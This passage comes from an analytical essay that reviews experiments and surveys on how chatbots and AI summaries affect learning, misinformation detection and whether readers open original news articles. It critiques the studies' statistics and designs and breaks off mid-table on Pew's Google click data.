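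Kreijkes and colleagues point out that the test covered only the passages, so a student who had learned about Nelson Mandela's life earned no marks for it. This is a fair but incomplete defence of the chatbot. The comprehension questions required students to combine the passage with background knowledge, so some of what they learned from the chatbot should have helped, yet they did better on those questions too when they had taken notes. Perhaps they rarely asked for the background they needed. Or they may have spent so long on matters around the passage that they paid less attention to the passage itself, which would be displacement. The chat logs don't show how closely anyone read, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

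Timing could also explain some of the contrast. People took the news quiz after reading, while the students were tested three days later. An explanation might help readers follow a story at first without helping them remember it days later, but neither experiment tested the same material at both points.

### Measuring effort

Showing that AI help replaces mental effort requires evidence about effort, and some experiments provide more of it than others. Ouyang reports neither reading times nor any other measure of effort, so people who had a supplement may have read the article either more or less carefully than those who didn't.

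In the school experiment, students reported putting in less effort with the chatbot than when taking notes, as measured by a single five-point question. They also finished between a minute and a minute and a half sooner with the chatbot, but time spent did not predict their scores, and adjusting for it left the advantage of notes unchanged. The researchers inferred that the drop in effort caused the drop in learning, but they did not test whether the students who reported less effort scored lower. Students reported no clear difference in effort between using the chatbot alone and using it with notes, yet they learned slightly more with notes, which counts against a simple version of that explanation.

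Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, studied a purpose-built reading tool and found that notes with more AI involvement took less time and less self-rated effort. When they tested comprehension two hours later, they found no difference between any of the methods, including notes that people wrote entirely by themselves. The test had only six questions on each text, however, so it could have missed a modest effect.

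AI help does not always shorten reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that in an experiment with news searches, people who received AI answers spent 19.7% longer in total on article and search pages, and about the same time per word on the articles. Longer reading does not necessarily mean better understanding.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested 201 adults on reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for five questions, then lost it without warning for the last three. On those three, they answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for people who had never had the AI. The researchers measured effort by recording when people gave up. The group that lost the AI skipped 8% of these questions, compared with 1% for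 the other group. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time.

Skipped questions account for only part of the lower score among people who had lost the AI. On the questions they attempted, they got about 83% right, compared with about 90% for the others. A related experiment on fractions suggests that the type of help matters. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked unaided throughout. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

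The reading experiment measured unassisted performance on new texts and did not test what people remembered of the texts they had read with help. Its results suggest that someone used to asking a chatbot might give up sooner on a difficult news article when she has to read it alone. However, Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after removing the AI, and the participants had little reason to persist because there was no penalty for skipping a question. A tenant who wants to know whether her rent will go up has a much better reason to finish an article.

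## Learning from an AI digest compared with learning from web pages

A tenant who asks a chatbot about the rent control ruling has no article open beside the answer. Researchers have tested something close to this by having people learn about a topic from either an AI answer or a web search, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, people who learned from AI wrote less substantial advice afterwards than people who searched the web. In another, people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved at telling true claims from false ones about as much as people who used a search engine.

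### Writing advice for a friend

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) report seven advice experiments, with 10,462 participants in total, in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. One group researched the subject through Google and the other asked ChatGPT. Everyone then wrote the friend some advice.

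Across the experiments, people who learned from an AI summary spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought and time into writing the advice and felt less ownership of it. Their texts were shorter and more alike. The texts also contained fewer references to facts, according to the journal's press release, which the library news site infoDOCKET (2025) reprinted.

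Melumad and Yun describe this as shallower knowledge. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, they judged depth from participants' own reports, other people's ratings and software that extracts information from text. None of these is a test with right and wrong answers. A participant might have learned a lot about tomatoes but written little because the friend was imaginary. Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, though the results also held in later experiments on topics that mattered to them personally.

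In the school experiment on note-taking, students rated the chatbot more helpful for learning than notes but remembered less after using it. In Melumad and Yun's study, by contrast, participants who had used AI said they had learned less, so they don't seem to have mistaken a fluent answer for a thorough understanding of the subject.

Hedrih gives the direction of these differences but not their size, which matters because large experiments can detect very small effects. With 1,104 people in two equal groups, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations would be statistically significant. If the difference were that small and we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had searched the web would have the higher score only 53% of the time. The true differences may be much larger, but we can't infer that from the sample size alone.

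Short advice can still be good, so Melumad and Yun had 1,501 people rate the participants' advice without knowing its source. According to infoDOCKET, the raters found advice based on AI answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. This is the best evidence that the thinner advice lacked something useful. But the raters judged how the advice came across, not whether it was correct, and longer text may simply look better informed.

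### The same facts as links or as a summary

The second experiment tested whether people gained shallower knowledge from ChatGPT than from Google only because ChatGPT gave them fewer facts. Each of the 1,979 participants typed one query about growing vegetables. The researchers then showed everyone the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. People who read the summary still gained shallower knowledge, so a shortage of facts can't explain the whole difference.

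Yun told NMSU, the university where he teaches, that web search "forces you to pose queries, compare sources and synthesize". Posing queries can't explain the benefit of seeing websites in this experiment, because it used a single query and nobody could refine a search or ask a follow-up question. The people who saw websites may have gained from comparing the pages and putting the information together.

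The people who read web pages may instead have gained from having more to read. Two sets of results can contain the same core facts but different text. A gardening site might repeat the advice about frost in different words, or illustrate it with a story about ruined beans, and a summary would probably leave these out. The repetition could help people remember the advice, and the stories could make what they wrote more varied.

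Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a third group who read one long article that already combines all the facts. These readers would get the detail without having to combine it themselves. They would also be the most useful comparison for news, because a news report is this kind of text.

In the third experiment, all participants used Google to research how to lead a healthier life. Some used ordinary search results and others used an AI Overview, which again led to shallower knowledge. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to ChatGPT, such as people's habits with it or opinions of it. In an everyday search, people can scroll past the summary to the links, which might reduce the effect for those who do.

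### Adding links to the answer

Results were the same as before when about 800 people took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that linked to web pages. The links might have helped if the trouble with a summary is that it hides the sources, but only about one in four participants clicked on any of them, Science News Explores reports.

Most of these people therefore learned from the summary alone. The experiment shows the effect of offering links in a chatbot's answer, not the effect of reading the linked pages. Melumad and Yun take the low number of clicks as a sign that participants weren't motivated to learn more. The answer may also have covered everything they needed for a few paragraphs to a friend. In either case, adding links did not bring their learning up to the level of web search.

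Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on the research for Science News Explores, thinks chatbot users could get some of the benefits of web search by following the chatbot's links or checking its facts. This is plausible, but a fair test would need to randomly assign some users to open the sources, since keen learners are more likely to open them anyway.

*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), an earlier and much smaller experiment, fits the same pattern. It randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google and then recommend what people should do. The ChatGPT users found the task less mentally demanding, but their recommendations showed less depth. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) found that learners had richer and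 more nuanced interactions with a language model than with a search engine, but did not learn more overall. The study tested only 20 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

### True and false claims about British politics

The British experiments in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge more directly. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, first surveyed 2,499 adults just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. When the survey asked people to pick their sources of political information from a list, only 9% chose chatbots, so the estimate depends on how the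 question is asked.

In the main experiment, 1,147 people used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. One true statement was that a prison place costs about as much as a year at Eton College, and one false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a search engine and others used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). The two topics each person had not researched served as a comparison, because ratings might change a little on a second attempt even without research.

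Researching the topics with either a chatbot or web search made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones. In the statistical model, research raised the odds of stronger agreement with a true statement, relative to a false one, by about 30% (a coefficient of 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32). The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users took an average of 17.9 minutes over both topics, slightly less than the 19.8 minutes searchers took.

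Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search increased knowledge "to the same extent", which is a little stronger than their results support. They had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show equivalence, they would need the whole interval around the estimate to fall inside that range, but it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are compatible with an advantage for search about a third as large as the average gain from doing research, or an advantage for chatbots half as large as that gain. The experiment found no sign of a difference between the tools, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

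Results from the United States make a large difference less likely. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no outside help in two nationally representative experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. They also had a better understanding of the content they had looked up than Google users did, the opposite of what one might expect from the gardening experiments.

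In a second British experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed versions of GPT-4o to flatter users' existing beliefs or to persuade them of a particular view. People who talked to these versions ended up with much the same beliefs about the statements as people who talked to the ordinary one. This is reassuring about slanted answers, but the researchers told the persuasive version to use only true information, so the comparison reveals little about what happens when a chatbot gives people false information.

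### Accuracy and depth are different outcomes

The advice experiments and the political ones can both be right because they measured different things. After reading a chatbot's short answer about the ruling, the tenant might correctly say that the court did not hold rent control itself unconstitutional. But she might struggle to explain to a neighbour why an exemption for religious institutions made the whole petition fail, and what its supporters would have to change before trying again.

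Depth doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Someone who has spent an hour on gardening websites might write long, original advice that includes several myths. Melumad and Yun's raters might not have noticed, because they rated how helpful and trustworthy they found the advice and didn't check whether it was correct.

The tasks also required different kinds of research. The British participants had rated statements on their topics before they began, so they had a good idea of which claims to check, and a chatbot suits that kind of question. In an essay for The Conversation, Melumad similarly accepts that chatbots are useful for quick factual answers but doubts their value for developing deep knowledge. People writing advice about a garden had no list of claims and first had to find out what was worth knowing. A page of different websites may show them that better than a chatbot's reply to whatever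 they thought to ask.

A true-or-false test can even lower someone's score for knowing more. One of the British statements, which the researchers counted as true, was that renewables already provide half of the UK's energy. That is roughly right for electricity but much too high for total energy, which includes petrol and the gas that heats most homes. A participant who learned this difference while researching the subject should have agreed with the statement less, and the researchers would have scored that as a loss of knowledge. One doubtful statement among dozens barely affects the average, but the results could not have shown this kind of learning.

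The two sets of results would be easier to reconcile if either team had given the same people both kinds of test. The studies differed in topics and conditions as well as outcomes. The British chatbot users could hold a conversation and spent about nine minutes on each topic, while participants in Melumad and Yun's second experiment had one query and no follow-up. Those participants might have had more to say about vegetables if they could have asked questions for a few minutes.

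### From gardening to the news

The political experiments are most relevant to what readers learn about what happened in a news story, and the advice experiments to what they learn about how to respond. Melumad and Yun suggest that chatbots may be less useful than web search for procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do things. If the gardening results apply to renting, the advice that immigrants in Virginia took from Copilot may have had less depth than what they could have gathered from a few websites on tenants' rights. Neither set of experiments directly tested how well people could explain why an event happened.

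The variety that Melumad and Yun counted in favour of web search matters less for news. Varied gardening advice may be useful because there are many good ways to grow beans. If 50 tenants explain the court's reasoning in almost the same words, and the explanation is correct, the similarity does no harm. It becomes a problem when the chatbot is wrong, since all 50 may repeat the mistake, or when they all leave out the same side of a dispute.

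Comparing a chatbot with a web search is also very different from comparing it with one article. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more from the web because they have to find several sources and fit them together. Someone who reads a single report on the ruling does neither, because the reporter has already read the opinion, called both campaigns and combined the results into a story. By this reasoning, she should also end up with shallower knowledge than someone who searches the web, and the theory gives no reason to expect her to learn more from the article than from the chatbot's answer. An article might still teach her more because it is usually longer and includes quotations and details that the answer omits, but these experiments did not test that explanation.

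News is also harder for a chatbot to get right than gardening. Advice on planting tomatoes has not changed much in decades, so a model can learn it in training. The British researchers used chatbots that could not search the web, and most of their statements concerned matters that people had been writing about for years. To answer a question about yesterday's ruling, a chatbot first has to find the right report, and most errors in the BBC test arose at that step. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, by Jaidka and Furniturewala, studied news searches directly. The gender gaps in its title are gaps in political knowledge. The similar gains in the British experiments may therefore not hold for breaking news.

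Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in all these experiments, and most of them can now search the web. This should improve accuracy, but it is less clear that it would improve depth, because Melumad and Yun found that people learned less deeply from a summary even when it contained the same facts as the websites. More reliable answers might even give people less reason to look further. But newer chatbots can also give longer answers and adapt them better to what a person already knows, which might supply some of the detail that the early summaries lacked.

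Everyone in the web search groups had agreed to do research, but many people who ask a chatbot about a court ruling would not otherwise have spent ten minutes comparing websites. For people who would have looked nothing up, the most relevant comparison is with Taylor and Richey's control group, which had no outside help and learned less than the ChatGPT users.

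## A month of checking headlines with a chatbot

None of the experiments so far followed people for more than a few days, so they could miss slower changes in people who regularly ask a chatbot about the news. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for four weeks to see whether discussing news items with a chatbot made them better at spotting fakes on their own. It did not. Their accuracy on new items judged just after the conversations fell over the month, but their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, did not change significantly. The study is therefore much weaker evidence of a lost skill than its publicity suggested.

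### What happened in a session

Participants did the same tasks online in weeks 0, 2 and 4, for about 40 minutes each time. They first looked at four pictures with short headlines, two real news items and two generated by AI. They said whether each was real or fake and how confident they were, from 0 to 100.

They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot searched the web for the headline and checked the picture for signs of manipulation. If a participant had given the wrong answer, it argued for the right one. Otherwise, it supported the participant's answer. One participant thought a genuine picture of voting in a village in Kyrgyzstan was fake, with a confidence of 60, because the soldiers made it look staged. The chatbot replied that credible outlets had reported the vote and that security forces often guard polling stations in unstable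 countries. After a few more questions, the participant switched to "real", with a confidence of 100.

Each conversation could last up to nine rounds. Participants then rated the four items again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot's answer was right for every item in the study because the researchers had started with 55 items and removed the six it misjudged. Participants therefore had good reason to accept its answers. The study can show how people perform after they lose access to a reliable chatbot, but it can't measure over-reliance in the sense of believing a wrong answer.

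### Fifteen percentage points, mostly on fakes

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points (22.4 in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4). Accuracy on the new items that people judged alone afterwards fell over the month. The fall by week 4 was 15.3% according to the paper's abstract, and 15 percentage points according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

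The news release correctly gives the fall in percentage points. Rani and colleagues scored each answer as 1 or 0 and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line fell by 0.077 every two weeks, or about 15 percentage points over the month. Someone who started at 70% would end at about 55% after a fall of 15.3 percentage points, but at about 59% after a fall of 15.3%.

The table shows the results for new items judged after the conversation. The last column is calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

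| Items | Change every two weeks, in points (standard error) | p-value | Change over the month, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −7.7 (2.2) | below 0.001 | −15 (−24 to −7) |
| Fake | −12.9 (2.8) | below 0.001 | −26 (−37 to −15) |
| Real | −1.5 (3.0) | 0.62 | −3 (−15 to 9) |

The average participant misjudged about 0.6 more of the four new items in week 4 than in week 0, and most of the extra mistakes were failures to spot fakes. If people had only become more inclined to answer "real", they should also have recognised more of the real items. There is no sign that they did, although the interval does not rule out a modest rise.

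The paper also reports a direct comparison of week 4 with week 0 (F = 12.40, p < 0.001). This is the same test as the one for the straight line, reported as an F-value instead of a t-value (−3.52 squared is about 12.4), so it doesn't add independent support.

### Accuracy before each conversation

The 15-point figure compares judgements made straight after the conversations in week 4 with those made straight after the conversations in week 0, when participants had already used the chatbot once. It does not measure the change MIT News reported, a fall in unassisted performance "compared to before the study started". The closest measure of that change is accuracy at the start of each session, and Rani and colleagues found no significant change in it.

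At the start of week 4, after two earlier sessions with the chatbot, participants spotted fakes about as well as they had in week 0. They did worse only after talking to the chatbot again. This looks more like a temporary lapse in attention than a lost skill, which should have shown up as soon as they sat down. After letting the chatbot settle four items, they may have looked less carefully at the next four, and two weeks away may have been enough to restore their attention. The American adults who lost their AI sidebar partway through a reading test also did worse immediately afterwards, and that experiment had a comparison group.

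But a result that isn't significant doesn't show that nothing changed. Participants judged four items before each conversation and four new ones after it, so the two estimates of change over the month should be about equally uncertain, by roughly 9 points in either direction. A real 5-point decline in the judgments made before conversations could easily have gone undetected. To show that the decline was confined to judgments made after conversations, the researchers would need to test whether the two trends differ.

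The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim in the paper's title, that the conversations built no lasting skill. Participants discussed 12 items with a chatbot that had the right answers, but neither measure of their unassisted accuracy improved.

### Missing comparisons

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group doing the same tasks without the chatbot. Boredom could therefore explain the decline. Participants earned a flat $8 per session, and in week 4 they reached the final items near the end of their third 40-minute session. They may have hurried, and a person who only glances at a convincing fake will probably take it for a real picture. This would also explain why accuracy held up at the start of sessions but not at the end.

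The study may have had another condition. The public guide to its code, MIT Media Lab's *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment*, lists a script for a "two-condition comparison", but the paper reports only the persuasive chatbot. The paper also reports 4,536 ratings, although 67 people giving 36 ratings each would produce 2,412. A total of 4,536 would require exactly 126 people, so it may include participants from the other condition. The guide doesn't explain what that condition was. If it used a chatbot that behaved differently, researchers could compare the two to test whether the persuasive style matters, but they would need a group without a chatbot to test the effect of using one at all.

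Dropout is less of a problem for the main result. The researchers recruited 105 people, of whom 28 left before the end and 10 failed attention checks. The analysis compares the same 67 people at each point, so a change in who was in the sample can't explain the decline. But people who stick with a repetitive study for a month may differ from those who leave, so the size of the decline may not apply to others.

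The difficulty of the items could matter more. Rani and colleagues divided 49 items among three sessions, about 16 in each, and report no check that the fakes were equally hard each time. If week 4 had eight fakes, and three were so convincing that only 20% of people caught them, compared with 80% for the others, accuracy on fakes would be 22.5 points lower than in a week without such convincing items. That is most of the reported fall, and it would occur even if the participants had not changed. The published test adjusts for differences between people but not between items, so its small p-value does not rule this out.

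The stable scores at the start of sessions might count against this explanation. If each session's items all came from one pool, a batch of hard-to-spot fakes should have lowered accuracy both before and after the conversation. The paper does not make clear whether the items came from one pool. Showing the same items to different people in different weeks would have avoided the problem.

### Asking questions and giving answers

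The researchers used a language model to label the chatbot's tactics in each conversation, then checked which tactics correlated with better detection of fakes. Guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?", correlated with higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did following up on the participant's reasons (0.19). Both tactics correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation. Valdemar Danry, who led the study with Anku Rani, told MIT News that choosing between asking and telling is "very much a trade-off between speed and effort".

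The case against direct answers is less clear. The researchers' own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, reports that people tended to do worse later when the chatbot gave the answer away immediately. But in the paper, the significant correlation for giving away the answer (−0.31) and the strongest one for guiding questions (0.46) are both with accuracy before the conversation. Rani and colleagues suggest that these correlations reflect learning, which is possible for weeks 2 and 4, when participants had earlier conversations to learn from.

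The influence could also run the other way, with poor detection leading to more direct answers from the chatbot. The chatbot received each participant's rating before it replied, and its instructions were to bring that rating into line with the truth. If someone had taken a fake for a real picture, following those instructions meant correcting the mistake, which favored stating the facts. There was more room for questions if the person had already spotted the fake. People who enjoy reasoning about pictures may also have drawn more questions from the chatbot and done better on their own anyway.

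The published counts also imply that each correlation rests on only 48 cases, although participants discussed about 800 items in total. With so few cases, a correlation of 0.29 barely reaches statistical significance and 0.19 falls well short. The researchers tested many tactics against three measures of accuracy, so a few correlations would probably look significant by chance. Not every kind of question went with better results. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse on new items afterwards (−0.42).

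Asking users questions may still be a promising feature for news tools, but a fair test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers.

### People who felt they were learning

Rani and colleagues also asked participants in weeks 0 and 4 whether the chatbot had taught them to identify false information, and how they had thought about its replies. They used the answers to sort the 67 participants into five groups. They called 14 of them (21%) "Dependency Developers" because their answers suggested they had shifted from judging for themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. One participant said in week 4 that the chatbot had checked the stories, and described being "fairly passive in this process".

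This is a vivid description of cognitive offloading, but the group's boundaries are doubtful. The paper uses the same participant, and the same remark about being passive, to illustrate the "Growing Skeptics", who had supposedly become more critical of the chatbot. A person can be both passive and critical, but if one answer fits both groups, 21% can't be a precise estimate of how many people became dependent.

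Another 18 people, or 27%, began as sceptics but later said the chatbot had helped them learn. The researchers call them "Progressive Learners" and argue that they felt they were improving while their performance declined. But that decline is an average for all 67 participants, and the paper gives no separate accuracy figure for these 18, so some may have improved. Each session had only four new items, too few to show whether any one person improved, since a single lucky guess changes the score by 25 points. It is safer to conclude that feeling helped is not evidence of learning, as with the students in England who preferred the chatbot but remembered more after taking notes.

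The transcripts give some sign of growing reliance. The researchers' measure of participants' agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, while their measure of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. But these measures count keywords, and the list for agreement includes "yes", "okay" and "alright". The chatbot often ended its replies by asking whether an explanation had helped, so a polite "yes" would count as agreement. It would also be reasonable for participants to learn to agree more often with a chatbot that is always right.

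### Correcting a belief and spotting a new fake

Rani and colleagues modelled their chatbot on one that had produced much more encouraging results. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) randomly assigned people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo or to have a conversation about something unrelated. The main analyses covered 2,044 believers. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

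Those figures come from a correction that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026. *Science* had earlier issued an expression of concern because the published analysis had not screened participants as the paper described and the public data contained stray rows, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The main finding still held after the correction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

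A chatbot can have a lasting effect on what someone believes about one claim without making them better at judging the next. If it convinces the Springfield tenant that the court did not ban rent control, she may well remember that two months later, but the correction won't help her tell whether a picture of a protest outside the courthouse is genuine.

Research on why the debunking conversations work fits this explanation. The effect held across most of the variations tested in *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people. But it disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence, according to Rani and colleagues' account of that research. People may keep mostly facts about the theory they discussed from these conversations. *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, an experiment with 1,224 believers, similarly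 points to factual correction.

One of the 2024 results fits less neatly, because discussing one conspiracy theory with the chatbot also slightly weakened belief in unrelated ones that the chatbot had not addressed. A general increase in doubt could explain this. More doubt would count as an improvement on a list of conspiracy theories, but half of the items in the headline study were real, so participants who doubted everything would have lost as many correct answers as they gained.

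Conversations of this kind may also help with recent events. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that researchers have used them to counter theories that were still emerging. But the benefit depends on the chatbot's instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the theory found the AI more informative. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

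### Headlines without articles

Participants in the month-long study judged headlines and pictures and had no article to open, so the results can't show whether the chatbot drew attention away from one. The researchers also didn't test whether people understood the news behind the pictures. At most, the decline suggests that someone who has just had a few stories checked by a chatbot may look less carefully at the next headline.

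The unassisted task also left out the chatbot's most useful step, looking for other reports. In the researchers' early tests, the chatbot classified every item correctly when it had the picture and web search, but only about 43% when it had the picture alone. According to the chatbot's instructions, participants could not look anything up or read its sources. So when they judged new items alone, they were attempting a task that the chatbot did badly without web search.

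One participant said the chatbot had taught them to check a story against several credible sources and to be suspicious if only one site carried it. This is sensible advice for people who can search the web, but participants had no chance to use it during the test.

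## Whether chatbot users still open the original article

In surveys, about four in ten people who use chatbots for news say they often open the original article. Click records show this happening far less, though most of them come from Google searches with an AI summary at the top, not from chatbots. A randomised experiment has shown that these summaries cause people to visit fewer websites. It is much harder to say what people who ask ChatGPT about the news would otherwise have read.

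### Chatbots alongside other news habits

In October 2025, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation (*Action, Ease & Personalization*, 2026). The interviewees shared their screens and showed how they used chatbots to keep informed. None relied on a chatbot alone to find out what was happening. They also used news sites, search engines, YouTube and social media. Only one of the US interviewees regularly asked a chatbot for headlines, compared with at least six of those in India.

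Interviewees often used a chatbot after they had seen the news. They complained that news stories start in the middle and bury the background, so they asked a chatbot who a public figure was or how another country's legal system worked. Using a chatbot led one American to read more. After reading a news story, this person asked the chatbot for other perspectives, read the pages it linked to, and came back with more questions. Others said they turned to a chatbot after an article to work out what they could do about something like tariffs, but the researchers did not see anyone do this during the interviews.

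The researchers' choice of interviewees makes it less surprising that chatbots supplemented other news. Interviewees had to use a chatbot at least weekly and say they followed current events at least somewhat closely. Someone who had given up on the news and now asks ChatGPT when a story affects them might not have qualified. A person who used to read five articles a day and now reads two would still count as using chatbots to supplement other news.

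The same interviewees rarely opened the links in a chatbot's answer. Like the Copilot users who looked up thyme, they took the presence of links as a sign that the answer was accurate. They checked an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake could have serious consequences. One American who wanted to know their rights when immigration agents were active nearby compared ChatGPT with Gemini and read pages from law firms. Some Indian interviewees confirmed visa requirements on official websites.

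These checks are sensible, but none involved a news report. A careful reader may skip the original article and consult the underlying document or a lawyer's explanation of it. Readers who rely on instinct to decide what to check can also miss errors, because a wrong answer that fits their expectations won't prompt them to look further.

### What people want from a chatbot

Larger surveys have found similar motives. The Reuters Institute asked people who get news from chatbots what they use them for, in 45 of the countries and territories covered by its Digital News Report. The most common use was asking follow-up questions (42%), followed by getting the latest news (35%), summaries (34%), judging whether a source is reliable (33%) and making news easier to understand (30%). In Canada and the UK, summaries were the most common use.

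It is hard to tell from these figures how many people had an article in front of them. People might ask a follow-up question after reading a news report or only the chatbot's previous answer. The tenant in Springfield might ask for a summary of an article she has open, or of a ruling she has read nothing about.

In the survey, 42% said they use chatbots for news because they want more depth or explanation, and 39% because it is faster than other ways of getting news. Readers who want speed have a reason not to open the original article. Those who want depth might well open it, but they may not if the chatbot's explanation is enough for them.

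Speed matters more in the Reuters Institute's other survey, which asked about AI use in general. Simon reports that 64% of respondents chose a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, and 56% chose being able to use ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Yet most of those who use it for news trust what it tells them, which leaves them with little reason to read the original article as well.

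Simon also reports that people who use AI for information say they now use news less, and that they have cut back even more on search engines. This is consistent with the interviews, since people can keep all their old sources and use each of them less. But people are not very good at judging why their habits changed. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), the share of people who use news organisations' websites and apps has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2020. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news, and they are unusually keen on news, so chatbots can't account for most of that fall. Asking people who don't use AI whether they have also cut back on news would show how much of the reported change is part of a general decline.

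### Four percent of everyone

Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% figure is correct but misleading. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the figures under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources".

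The 4% who often click are a share of all respondents, but only 9% of respondents in these places asked a chatbot about the news. Among those chatbot users, 42% often click, according to the Reuters Institute's overview. The Decoder explained below its heading that the gap partly reflects the small number of users, but a reader who saw only the heading would be misled.

The table shows how much the choice of group matters. The last column for search and social media is calculated from the other two.

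| Starting point | Always or often click, as a share of all respondents | Always or often click, as a share of users | Share who use it for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% | 9% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% | about 43% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% | about 47% |

The share of users who say they often click through is slightly lower for chatbots than for search, but higher than for social media. For chatbots, it ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. In countries with few chatbot users, percentages of all respondents are almost useless for estimating this share. In the UK, for example, 4% of respondents use chatbots for news and 1% say they often click through from them. Because both figures are rounded, the share of users who often click through could be anywhere from 11% to 43%.

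The Reuters Institute warns against reading much into the comparison between platforms, because different kinds of people use them. It classes 38% of chatbot news users as "news lovers", compared with 22% of respondents overall. News lovers probably open more articles whichever platform they start from. If they click from chatbots only about as often as ordinary users click from search engines, the chatbot may be discouraging them from clicking. Many of them presumably use search engines for news too, so comparing each person's answers about both would be more informative.

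The 42% is the share of people who say they click "always or often". The proportion of answers that lead to a click could be much lower, since someone who asks a chatbot ten questions about the news in a week and opens three articles might reasonably say "often". People may also misremember what they do, or give the answer that makes them sound conscientious. In Melumad and Yun's experiment with a version of ChatGPT that showed links, only about a quarter of participants clicked on any of them, though people may have less reason to click for gardening advice than for news.

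### Clicking to check the answer

The Reuters Institute asked people who click through why they do it. Wanting more detail was the most common reason on every platform, but fewer people gave it for chatbots (51%) than for search engines (59%) or social media (60%). Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source.

This makes sense given what each platform shows. A social media post might contain only a headline and a picture, so anyone who wants the story has to open the article. Chatbot users already have the story and only have to decide whether to believe it. The differences are modest, at 9 percentage points or less, and cover only people who say they click.

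The reason for a click affects how much of the article gets read. A tenant who opens a news report to check whether a court really objected to a religious exemption may find the sentence and close the page. That is enough to correct a false takeaway, and so protects her against over-reliance on the chatbot. She still misses the rest, including anything she didn't know to ask about. A publisher would count the visit the same way whether she read one sentence or the whole article.

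### Google searches with and without a summary

Browsing records don't depend on what people remember or think it polite to say. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the records of 900 American adults who let researchers track the pages they visited in March 2025. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches. The researchers repeated each search in April, and 18% produced an AI summary.

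| What people did next | Search page with a summary | Search page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | not applicable |
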